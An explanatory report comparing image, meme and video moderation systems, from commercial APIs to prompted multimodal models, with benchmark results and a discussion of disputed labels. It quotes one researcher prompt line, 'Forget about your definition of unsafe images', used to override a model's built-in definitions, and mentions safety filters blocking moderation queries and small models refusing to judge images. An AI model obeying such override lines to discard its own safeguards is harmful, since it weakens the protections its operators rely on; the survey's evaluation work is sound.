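Google's SafeSearch has the shortest list. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories of image content: adult, violent, "racy", medical and "spoof" (roughly, a picture altered as a joke). Adult content includes cartoons as well as photographs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API* reference. SafeSearch returns one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so a developer has only four places to put a threshold. A separate "unknown" value keeps a missing judgment from looking like a low score.

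Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety screens text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives limits of 10,000 characters for text and 4 MB for an image. A preview feature judges images and text together. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, the feature covers only hate, but it can read words inside an image, which is useful for memes.

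Azure returns a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6, which measures something different from omni-moderation's scores, and the definitions of these levels take context into account. Level 0 includes journalistic, scientific and medical uses of sensitive terms, and level 2 includes material that explores a fictional world. If the model recognised the war-film frame as fiction, a forum that blocks only level 4 and above would let it through. Omni-moderation's violence score can't distinguish fictional violence from real violence. But Microsoft warns that Azure may fail to analyse content in context, so a platform should test how well it does so before relying on it.

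Azure customers can add their own categories through two preview features, one to train a category for English text and the other to define emerging patterns in text and images.

Mistral AI's moderation service accepts only text, though its separate Shieldstral model accepts images. *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists 11 categories. Several are aimed at chatbots, covering tailored medical, financial or legal advice and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Another category, personal information, has no direct counterpart in the other four services' lists. Scores run from 0 to 1, and developers can set a threshold for each category. A threshold of 1 switches a category off. In Mistral's sample output, two categories switched off this way have a score of 0 and the result "violated: false", which a reader could mistake for a clean result, as with omni-moderation. The API reference also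 mentions an optional field for "named moderation queries", which might allow custom policies, but doesn't explain it further.

### Comparing coverage of images

The five lists use different category names and boundaries, so the table matches each provider's documented categories to a common set. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sorts unsafe images into these 11 categories, which are taken from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. "Yes" means the service lists the category for images, and a dash means it lists nothing comparable. Where a service's image coverage is narrower, the table shows what it does cover.

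| UnsafeBench category | OpenAI omni-moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | Azure AI Content Safety | Mistral moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Text only | Hate symbols | – | Yes | Text only |
| Harassment | Text only | – | – | Unclear | Text only, in part |
| Violence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text only |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Text only |
| Sexual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text only |
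| Shocking | Graphic violence | Gore, corpses, rude gestures | Violent or medical images | Violence | Text only, in part |
| Illegal activity | Text only (advice) | Drugs | – | – | Text only |
| Deception | – | – | – | – | – |
| Political | – | – | – | – | – |
| Health | – | – | Medical images | – | Text only (advice) |
| Spam | – | Gambling, pills | – | – | – |
| *Input* | Text, images | Images, stored video | Images | Text, images | Text |
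| *Result* | Score, 0 to 1 | Confidence, 0 to 100 | Likelihood in words | Severity 0, 2, 4 or 6 | Score, 0 to 1 |
| *Custom categories* | None | Trained on the customer's images | None | Yes, in preview | None explained |

Some of the matches are debatable. Microsoft defines hate as an attack based on someone's identity, which would exclude ordinary insults, but its example of correctly detected hate is "you are an idiot". Harassment is therefore marked "unclear" for Azure. No system can recognise spam from a single image, because spam means unsolicited bulk content. Rekognition gets partial credit for spam only because the dataset's examples include advertisements for casinos and pills.

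The taxonomy suits an image generator better than a social network. Its political category includes ordinary pictures of politicians and protests, and its health category includes pictures of vaccination. Few platforms would want to block either, so the dashes in those rows matter little to most buyers. The dashes for deception, which here mostly means conspiracy theories, matter more to a platform with rules on misinformation. The taxonomy has no separate category for some common rules, such as bans on counterfeit goods or on publishing someone's address.

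Even so, the table shows that newer services do not always cover more policies. For images, omni-moderation covers three of the 11 categories and part of a fourth. Rekognition, which is older in design, covers the same three and parts of four others, including hate symbols and drugs, and also accepts video. SafeSearch is also older in design but covers less, so the age of the technology is a poor guide to how many categories a service covers. Omni-moderation has no hate category for images, but this is not an unavoidable weakness of moderation endpoints, because Azure has one.

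Omni-moderation can check text such as a threat or a comment that encourages self-harm, but Rekognition can't. A platform with both text and images could reasonably use the two together.

Specialised classifiers can be even more specific. Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation describes a detector just for Nazi symbols, uniforms and depictions of Hitler, and states that the detector does not cover other white supremacist or hate groups. A buyer can learn more from a list this detailed than from the single word "hate".

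The number of categories a free classifier covers can be misleading. Qu and colleagues used the documentation and training data of five free classifiers to determine which of 11 categories each one covers. Q16, which sorts images into morally positive and negative, covers nine, all but sexual content and spam. Researchers often pair it with NudeNet, a nudity detector, which brings the total to ten. But Q16 gives the same label to every image it classifies as morally negative, so a platform can't use it to identify which rule an image breaks, and it would be of little use to a platform that bans hate but allows war photography.

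### The accuracy that OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet also gives an AUPRC for each category. The figures are all for text and come from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024.

| Category | AUPRC, text only | Accepts images? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Yes |
| Violence | 0.875 | Yes |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.872 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Yes |
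| Harassment | 0.832 | No |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.826 | Yes |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.790 | No |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | No |
| Illicit advice, violent | 0.725 | No |
| Hate, threatening | 0.711 | No |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 | Yes |
| Harassment, threatening | 0.637 | No |

Every narrow category in the table scores lower than the broader one it belongs to. Threatening hate scores below hate, and instructions for self-harm score below self-harm. The narrow categories may be harder to recognise, or they may be rarer in the test data, which by itself lowers AUPRC. A buyer can't separate these explanations without knowing the share of violating items in each category. The model may be good at sexual content and poor at threats, but the table isn't enough to establish that.

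The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same data. OpenAI ran its tests on public datasets, so another provider could in principle repeat them. The sheet names Perspective API as the baseline but does not include Perspective's scores.

The table doesn't show how accurately the model screens images. Accuracy could differ a lot between text and images even within one category, because a model that recognizes a written description of an injury may still miss an injury in a dark photograph. The sheet also doesn't state the thresholds at which the model flags content, so a buyer can't work out how many violations the default setting would miss. OpenAI tested this same model in 2024, but slang and coded language have changed since then.

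OpenAI's figures for other languages are relative to its previous model. At the 2024 launch, OpenAI reported that the new model improved on its predecessor by 42% in a test of 40 languages and did better in 98% of them. Telugu had the largest gain, at 6.4 times the previous score. Because AUPRC can't exceed 1, the older model must have scored below 0.16 in Telugu, so the new model could still perform much worse in Telugu than in English.

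Other providers mostly leave customers to measure accuracy themselves. Microsoft writes that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for its service, and AWS recommends that customers test Rekognition on their own data. The advice is sensible because accuracy depends on what a platform's users post, but it means buyers have to run their own tests before they can compare products.

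Microsoft suggests starting with about 50 items per category. A test that small can reveal a serious failure but can't reliably show which of two similar systems is better. If a system catches 45 of 50 violating images, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If two systems have true recalls of 85% and 92%, the worse one could easily score higher.

### What a prompted model can be asked

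A prompted model has no fixed category list. A developer can ask it whether a picture shows a counterfeit handbag, a hateful symbol or a political advertisement, and can write the rule in the platform's own words. This potentially gives it wider coverage of image policies than any of the five services in the table. The claim of broader coverage is strongest for images, but it has limits even there.

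Many general models run behind safety filters, and the posts a platform most needs to check are the ones most likely to trigger them. For example, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* says that the Azure OpenAI Service runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers. When a platform asks such a model about a violent threat, the threat is part of the prompt, so the filter may block the request before the model answers. For text models that Azure hosts through serverless deployments, Microsoft's *Model catalog content safety* describes a default filter that blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm of medium severity or higher.

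Providers may relax these filters for some customers. In October 2025, Amazon began to let businesses with an approved use case customise the moderation settings of two Nova models, though the controls that protect children and privacy stay in place (AWS News Feed, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). A platform that plans to screen graphic material with a prompted model should therefore ask about filters and usage rules before building anything.

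The developer also has to decide what a blocked request or a refusal means. Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe", reasoning that the image had triggered the model's safeguards. This is cautious, but it replaces the platform's policy with the provider's. If the film forum did the same, it would remove gory film stills that its own rules allow. This problem is less likely when a prompted model applies rules that the provider's filters don't cover, such as a review site's ban on fake reviews.

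Even when the model answers, it may be wrong. Qu and colleagues assumed that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, covered all 11 categories because the taxonomy came from OpenAI. They had not confirmed this from documentation. In their test, the model missed some neo-Nazi tattoos. They were also unsure whether a model would follow the policy it received, so one of their prompts included the instruction "Forget about your definition of unsafe images".

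A developer using omni-moderation who knows where to look can see that it did not check an image for hate, but a prompted model gives no such signal. It can return an equally confident "no violation" whether it recognised everything in the picture or missed the symbol that mattered. A platform therefore has to test the model separately on each rule, using images that people have already labelled.

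## Comparisons on labelled images and videos

Researchers can compare screening systems by running them all on the same labelled images or videos. Unlike a provider's category list, such a test can show that one system performs better than another. Its results are only as reliable as the labels, and they apply best to content similar to what the researchers collected.

### UnsafeBench

UnsafeBench, the 2024 benchmark whose 11 categories appear in the coverage table above, tested both kinds of system on the same still images. Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to search a public collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. Removing images that nobody could classify, such as blurry ones, left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images.

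The test covered five free trained classifiers and three prompted models: OpenAI's GPT-4V and two small open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The researchers asked each prompted model about every image three times, with different wording, and took the majority answer. They scored each trained classifier only on the categories it covers.

| Category | Best trained classifier | Its F1 | GPT-4V's F1 |
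|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Q16 | 0.533 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | Q16 | 0.475 | 0.681 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.648 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | Q16 | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | Q16 | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | Q16 | 0.571 | 0.780 |
| Deception | Q16 | 0.652 | 0.673 |
| Political | MultiHeaded | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| Health | Q16 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
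| Spam | None | – | 0.537 |

GPT-4V beat the best trained classifier in eight of the ten categories that a trained classifier also covered. The other two prompted models had overall F1 scores of only 0.55 and 0.56, against 0.71 for GPT-4V, and Q16 beat both of them on hate, harassment, violence and deception. GPT-4V's lead was therefore specific to that model rather than a general advantage of prompting.

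GPT-4V was stricter than Q16 on hateful images, a difference the F1 scores don't show. GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the acceptable ones. Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. A platform that has people check every flag might prefer GPT-4V, but for the same number of correct flags, GPT-4V would produce about twice as many wrong ones as Q16. Fifty-eight of the hateful images got past both systems, including some that showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

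The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of system. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether an image was safe, 0.68 when it included definitions, and 0.71 when it also told the model to forget its own definition. Two free classifiers, Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet, together reached 0.665 on the categories they cover, which is higher than GPT-4V's score with the simplest prompt. GPT-4V was also slow and expensive, at about 50 minutes and $20 per 1,000 images.

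Both kinds of system generally did worse on AI-generated images than on web images. For sexual content, the F1 of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.83 on web images to 0.73 on generated ones. For hateful content, Q16's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and GPT-4V's from 0.56 to 0.25. Classifiers trained on photographs often missed nudity in a painted style. MultiHeaded, trained only on generated images, did better on generated sexual content than on photographs.

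### What 2026 models score on single images

GPT-4V is long out of date. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on UnsafeBench and on LlavaGuard, another set of labelled single images. They mainly studied harm that appears only when several harmless pictures are seen together, and trained their own model, MiShield-8B, to detect it. They did not train any of the models in the table on either test set.

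| Model | Accuracy on UnsafeBench | Accuracy on LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.9% | 81.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 66.4% | 79.1% |
| MiShield-8B | 77.9% | 83.3% |

These are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the F1 scores from 2024 to measure progress. About 60% of UnsafeBench images are safe, so a system that never flagged anything would score about 60%. Against that baseline, 76% is a modest result for some of the strongest models of early 2026.

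InternVL3.5-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, matched GPT-5.4 on both sets. Either extra size and general ability help little with this task, or something else limits the scores, quite possibly disagreement over the labels.

The table doesn't include older classifiers such as Q16 or any moderation endpoint. Lv and colleagues tested OpenAI's omni-moderation, but only on groups of images, so their study can't show how it compares with a prompted model on a single ordinary photo.

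### Prompted models and human reviewers on video

For video, the most detailed comparison comes from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable content. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six prompted models with the company's professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were in a dozen languages, and about a third were in English.

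The test used 500 videos for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Children's content is not harmful, but some advertisers, such as alcohol brands, have to avoid it. A third of the test therefore has little to do with moderation in the usual sense. Of the 1,500 videos, 823 belonged to the category they were tested for and 677 did not.

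People and models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The models also received the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. Gemini models received the video file, while the GPT and Llama models received still frames from each change of shot. For each category, the researchers asked a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol, and flagged the video if any answer was "yes". They switched off the providers' safety filters where they could.

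| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |
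| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |

The models have similar F1 scores but make very different errors. GPT-4o missed more than a third of the videos about death, injury and conflict, while Gemini 2.0 Flash missed one in twenty. But the published figures imply that Gemini also wrongly flagged roughly 23% of acceptable videos, compared with 7% for GPT-4o and 2% for people.

The human score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers' own labels served as the correct answers, after a senior colleague checked a sample and corrected mistakes. Reviewers lost points only when the senior colleague disagreed with them, while a model lost points for any disagreement with the final label. A second team of reviewers working independently would probably have scored lower.

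#### What the pictures added, and what they cost

Levi and colleagues also ran each model on text alone. Adding the visuals raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 from 0.86 to 0.91, and most of the gain came from the death, injury and conflict category, where F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91. GPT-4o gained nothing overall. The difference may be because Gemini received the whole video and GPT-4o only received stills, but Gemini may also be better at interpreting visuals. Text alone worked well because 89% of the risky videos could be identified from more than one form of content, such as both the picture and the title.

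Pictures were also the main expense, accounting for $381 of GPT-4o's $419. Larger models were not worth the money in this test, because GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o at about 6% of the cost. Llama was the most expensive model, although it is free to download. The researchers ran it on a local machine, probably less efficiently than large providers run their models, and calculated its cost from Google's cloud prices.

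At these rates, a million videos would cost about $17,000 to screen with GPT-4o-mini and $650,000 with human reviewers. Levi and colleagues suggest having people check only the videos that a high-recall model flags. On this test set, Gemini 2.0 Flash would have flagged about 960 of the 1,500 videos, saving only about a third of the human work. The saving would be larger on a platform where few videos are risky.

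#### Mistakes the models made

Several errors seem to come from a single misleading word. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama did the same with a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer". Gemini models labelled adult content about sex toys as children's content. The models generally did worse in languages other than English, though the study gives no scores by language.

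Human reviewers also made mistakes. One did not recognise the title character of the series *Dexter*, a serial killer, and passed a video that all six models correctly flagged.

The study didn't test a trained classifier, so it can't show whether a platform should replace one. The researchers also work for a company in the business they are evaluating, and newer versions have replaced all six models. The trade-off between recall and false positives is likely to hold for longer than the specific scores, because it depends partly on how the questions are worded and combined.

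### When labelled examples beat a larger model

Qu and colleagues also trained classifiers on 80% of the UnsafeBench images and tested them on the remaining 20%. A simple classifier on top of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, reached an F1 of 0.859. A version of LLaVA fine-tuned, or trained further, on the labels reached 0.844. GPT-4V, with only a prompt, scored 0.717.

The advantage disappeared across five outside datasets, where the fine-tuned LLaVA averaged 0.836 and GPT-4V 0.830, while the CLIP classifier fell to 0.752. On one of the five, the CLIP classifier's F1 was only 0.365. The classifiers had evidently learned much that was specific to UnsafeBench, either to its images or to the way three researchers had labelled them.

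Commercial trained classifiers can match foundation models on standard categories. In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images. Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, an older product than Azure AI Content Safety, got 95.2% right, Amazon Rekognition 94.4%, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt 92.7%. Two small open models did no better than chance, and over 70% of their errors were refusals to judge the image.

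The commercial tools did badly on a less standard rule. Of 300 frames from videos of school bullying, Sightengine flagged 41%, Rekognition 27% and Azure 6%. VModA, a system that Bao and colleagues built around prompted models, flagged 95% when it ran on GPT-4o. But the frames came from only 15 videos, and every frame counted as a violation, so the test could not measure false positives. VModA also queries the model about the whole image, enlarged details and written descriptions, often ten times each, and flags the image if any check finds a violation. This makes it slow and is likely to raise the number of false positives. In a separate test on photos of protests, VModA flagged 8% of those labelled completely non-violent when it ran on GPT-4o and 30% when it ran on LLaVA, while the commercial tools flagged between 0% and 4%.

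#### Memes

Memes are a harder test because a harmless picture and harmless words can be hateful together. Facebook built its Hateful Memes dataset in 2020 to test this. It includes versions of hateful memes made harmless by a different picture or caption, so a system that uses only the picture or only the caption will fail.

Training on memes similar to those being screened still improves accuracy a great deal. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) compared a small classifier trained on HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19, with four large prompted models on 354 test memes. The classifier got 88.0% right, compared with 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 69.5% for GPT-5.5, 68.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.8% for Kimi K2.6. The prompted models used about 270 to 1,400 tokens per meme, while the classifier was trained on a modest graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

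The prompt put the large models at a disadvantage. It defined a harmful meme as one that causes harm or has the potential to, and gave no examples. The classifier was trained on thousands of memes whose labels showed what the annotators considered harmful. A fairer test would give the prompted models the full annotation guidelines, though many platforms' policies are about as vague as this prompt.

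An Arabic dataset shows what kinds of errors lie behind such a gap. For *AHA-Memes*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 memes and had native speakers label them, at a cost of about $4,000. The researchers used 3,500 memes for training and 1,000 for testing. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful memes, and the last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

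| System | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes caught | Acceptable memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt only | 0.711 | 46% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, five examples in the prompt | 0.708 | 45% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompt only | 0.643 | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.628 | 28% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompt only | 0.499 | 10% | 1% |

The prompted models missed most of the hateful memes but rarely flagged an acceptable one. The fine-tuned model's lead therefore comes partly from a lower threshold for calling a meme hateful. A prompt that asked Gemini to flag doubtful cases might have narrowed the gap, though Kmainasi and colleagues found that asking for a rationale first barely changed the verdicts.

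Gemini 2.5 Pro read the dialect and recognised the meme templates, but it missed hateful memes because it classified implied attacks on religious groups or women as jokes. The examples in the prompt probably helped Qwen because they showed which jokes the annotators considered hateful. For each test meme, the researchers used the most similar labelled memes as examples, so this method still needs a labelled collection. A small classifier given only the Arabic text reached 0.709, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

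Fine-tuning does not always help. In *Labels or Input?* (2025), another study of hateful memes, fine-tuning raised the F1 of the small model SmolVLM from 43.6 to 54.5, but that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL only from 69.1 to 71.3. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.8 with just a prompt and 62.0 after fine-tuning. A model that already handles the task fairly well has less to gain from training on a small set of examples and may lose some of its general ability.

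Old or small prompted models are a poor choice for this task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.44 to 0.62 on hateful memes for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two open models. Half of the test memes were hateful, so flagging every meme would have given an F1 score of 0.67.

#### Moving a meme classifier to different memes

A classifier trained on one set of memes can perform very poorly on another. Sharma and Patil took four classifiers trained on memes about LGBTQ+ people and tested them on the Hateful Memes dataset. The classifiers were right only 55% to 61% of the time, although the task was still to label memes as hateful or not.

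Bao and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier called Pro-Cap, each trained on a different meme dataset, on both datasets. The version trained on Hateful Memes classified 70% of memes correctly on that dataset and 61% on HarMeme. The version trained on HarMeme got 78% right on HarMeme and 61% on Hateful Memes, where it caught only 5% of the hateful memes. GPT-4o, with a plain prompt, got 63% and 66% on the two datasets.

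GPT-4o thus performed more evenly across the two sets, but not well on either. About 37% of the Hateful Memes items and 35% of the HarMeme items were violations, so a system that never flagged anything would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy almost exactly. Accuracy is the only usable measure here, because the precision and recall that Bao and colleagues report for GPT-4o imply a very different share of violations from those for Pro-Cap.

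A platform needs to know whether its own posts will keep resembling its training examples, because new jokes, targets and events bring a meme classifier closer to the conditions in which Pro-Cap failed.

### Disputed labels

Wrong labels are common, and they lower the scores of both kinds of system. On UnsafeBench, the three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which is only moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Kmainasi and colleagues reached 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful, after several rounds of training annotators and revising the guidelines. They also cite a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on meme labels only 74% of the time.

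Bao and colleagues checked labels directly. They ran prompted models on public datasets, picked out items where the models contradicted the label, and had people look again:

| Dataset | Items tested | Items people rechecked | Original label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic images | 8,595 | 82 | 62 |
| Images of blood | 1,305 | 43 | 30 |
| Hateful Memes | 2,000 | 489 | 356 |
| HarMeme | 3,544 | 683 | 525 |

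In the pornography set, the labels were wrong for about three quarters of the system's apparent misses. Many of these were ordinary frames that the dataset's creators had labelled as pornography because they came from pornographic videos. The supposed blood was often red paint or a horror-themed picture.

The disputed labels make up 18% of the Hateful Memes sample and 15% of HarMeme. If the reviewers were right, a perfect system would score about 82% on that sample of Hateful Memes. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, because nobody rechecked memes where the models agreed with a wrong label. It could also be lower, because "hateful" is subjective and the second group of annotators may not have been better than the first. Two of the datasets' maintainers have confirmed corrections.

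Wrong labels probably favour trained classifiers. If annotators consistently misunderstood a slur, a classifier trained on their labels can learn the same mistake and be marked correct for repeating it on the test set, while a prompted model that understands the slur is marked wrong. This could explain part of the 9-point gap between Sharma and Patil's classifier and Claude Opus 4.6 on HarMeme, although the study was not designed to measure how much.

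Label errors also matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of ordinary object recognition, flagged as mislabelled 42% to 48% of the images that the five most accurate models got wrong. If UnsafeBench has a similar problem, the similar scores of GPT-5.4 and a model with 8 billion parameters may be due more to label errors than to similar ability.

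Video datasets also contain labelling errors. *SafeLens* (2026) gives examples from the training data of SafeWatch, a video moderation dataset. Automated labels marked one video as safe although it contained unverified medical claims, and another as sexual although it showed nothing sexual.

Some benchmark builders now use models to produce the labels. For their own dataset, MemeCF, Sharma and Patil had GPT-5.5 label each meme, then kept only those on which three other models gave confident answers, and reviewed these by hand. The filtering removes a lot of noise, but also the ambiguous memes that moderators find hardest. Using GPT-5.5's labels may also give similar models an undeserved advantage.

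### Other reasons a score may not carry over

A system can also lose points for applying a different definition from the one the annotators used. Bao and colleagues gave their prompted models Facebook's definition of hate, an attack on people based on characteristics such as race or religion, even for HarMeme, whose annotators had labelled a broader kind of harm. A meme that damages public health without attacking any group is harmful under HarMeme's definition but acceptable under Facebook's. Similarly, a system that sensibly allows a photo of a protest can be marked wrong in UnsafeBench's political category.

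Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, instructed models to take on political personas and gave them moderation tasks that included the Hateful Memes dataset. Overall accuracy barely changed, but how readily the models called content harmful varied with the persona's politics. On a politically targeted task, the personas tended to understate the harm in attacks on their opponents. A platform that compares models only on overall accuracy would miss such differences in how they treat users.

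Precision and F1 also need recalculating for a live stream, because violations make up between a third and just over half of most of these test sets.

Finally, a system may have seen the test items before. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) points out that Harm-P, a set of memes about US politics, contained many duplicates across its training and test portions. A classifier could score well on those by remembering them. Prompted models may also have seen test images, because Hateful Memes has been public since 2020 and UnsafeBench took its web images from LAION-5B, a collection that developers use to train image models. Providers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model has seen the images, or even the labels. A platform can avoid this problem by testing on its own recent posts, provided that it has not used them for training or published them.

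## Controlled tests of context and consistency

A labelled benchmark can show how often a system is wrong, but seldom why. Two photos from the web differ in many ways, so when a system flags one and passes the other, researchers cannot be sure which difference mattered. They therefore also construct test content, changing one element at a time, such as an object in a picture or the name of a group in a sentence, and keeping everything else the same. If the system's decision changes, that element is the likely cause.

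Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, did this with single images. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard and used an image-editing model to remove only what broke the policy, such as blood or a weapon. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and the researchers rejected more by hand, which left 1,510 pairs. They then gave each image to several multimodal models with the written policy.

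GPT-4o flagged 39% of the unsafe images and about 13% of the edited, harmless ones. Across the models, the most common mistake by far was calling both images safe. The similarity of the two images explains only part of this, because GPT-4o also caught just 46% of the unsafe images in the ordinary LlavaGuard set. Bigger models were no better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 caught 47% of the unsafe images in the pairs, while the 4-billion-parameter version caught 64%.

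Some errors probably arise before the model applies the policy. Helbling and colleagues found that the more similar the LLaVA 1.5 encoder's outputs were for the two pictures in a pair, the more likely the model was to get the pair wrong. If the encoder loses the detail that matters, rewording the policy won't recover it.

Image editors also tend to alter parts of a picture they weren't asked to change, which weakens the comparison. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) solves this by pasting only the edited region from one picture into the other, so that its 60 image pairs are identical everywhere else. Each picture and its accompanying text are harmless separately but can be unsafe together.

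### Harmless pictures that are harmful together

Harm can also come from the combination of pictures in one post. Lv and colleagues give the example of three images that would each be acceptable alone but together suggest a suicide by overdose: scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. A system that checks an album one picture at a time can classify every picture correctly and still miss this.

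To build a test, the researchers had language models invent harmful scenes in seven categories and split each scene into several individually harmless pictures. Image generators then produced the pictures. The researchers made most of the 1,434 harmful sets this way. They added an equal number of harmless sets to check whether a system wrongly flags them as harmful, and used 287 sets of each kind for testing.

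Moderation services normally take one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues combined the images in each set into a single image for these services. They tested the other models on both the combined image and the separate images.

| System | Separate images: harmful sets flagged | Separate images: harmless sets flagged | Joined image: harmful sets flagged | Joined image: harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
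| OpenAI omni-moderation | – | – | 16% | 3% |
| Baidu | – | – | 22% | 3% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 10% | 5% |
| Tencent | – | – | 30% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% | 59% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% | 64% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 4% | 40% | 1% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 10% | 70% | 3% |

With separate images, the three large prompted models caught 76% to 94% of the harmful sets, while no commercial service caught more than 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall but passed only 67% of the harmless sets. MiShield-8B, the researchers' own model, came close to Claude's recall and passed 90% of the harmless sets.

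The gap in recall between omni-moderation (16%) and GPT-5.4 (76%) exaggerates how much better GPT-5.4 understands context, partly because the two systems received different inputs. Joining the images cut GPT-5.4's recall from 76% to 59% and made it flag more harmless sets. Claude's recall fell further, from 94% to 64%, but it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless sets, so its accuracy dropped only from 81% to 78%. Joining the images apparently made Claude less likely to flag sets of either kind, and made GPT-5.4 worse at distinguishing harmful sets from harmless ones.

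Omni-moderation also scored low partly because it doesn't check images for hate, regulated goods such as drugs and weapons, or financial crime. These categories make up about 48% of the harmful sets in the full dataset. If the test portion has the same mix, omni-moderation's image categories cover only about 149 of the 287 harmful test sets. It flagged 47 sets, so it caught at most about 32% of those 149, still well below the 59% to 71% that the large prompted models reached with joined images.

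Meta's Llama Guard 4 did badly for a different reason. It flagged only 6% of the harmful sets, fewer than any commercial service, even though it could take the images separately. A model that accepts several images and has safety training can still fail at this task if that training concentrated on harm visible in a single picture or sentence.

#### How much the winner's score is worth

MiShield is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, that researchers trained on 2,294 sets, each with a three-sentence explanation that names the important objects, connects them across the pictures and draws a conclusion. Training raised the share of harmful sets it caught from 45% to 92%, while the share of harmless sets it flagged rose only from 4% to 10%.

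However, the training sets came from the same process as the test sets. When Lv and colleagues tested MiShield only on harm categories left out of its training, its accuracy was 86.7%, against 84.7% for GPT-5.4, a large prompted model. Its lead fell to 2 points, from more than 6 on the main test. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.5% on the same categories, so some of what MiShield learned did carry over to new kinds of harm.

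Even that test used images from the same sources. Most of the harmful sets consist of generated images, while some of the harmless ones come from existing tests of image understanding. A model trained on this mix could learn to treat generated images as a sign of harm, which would help it on this test but not on a real platform. This is unlikely to explain all of MiShield's improvement, because it also did well on UnsafeBench, which mixes real and generated images.

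The large prompted models also had an advantage, because GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped label the data. A set received an automatic label only when all three agreed. People reviewed the sets too, but in the test the three models will probably match any label that rests on their agreement.

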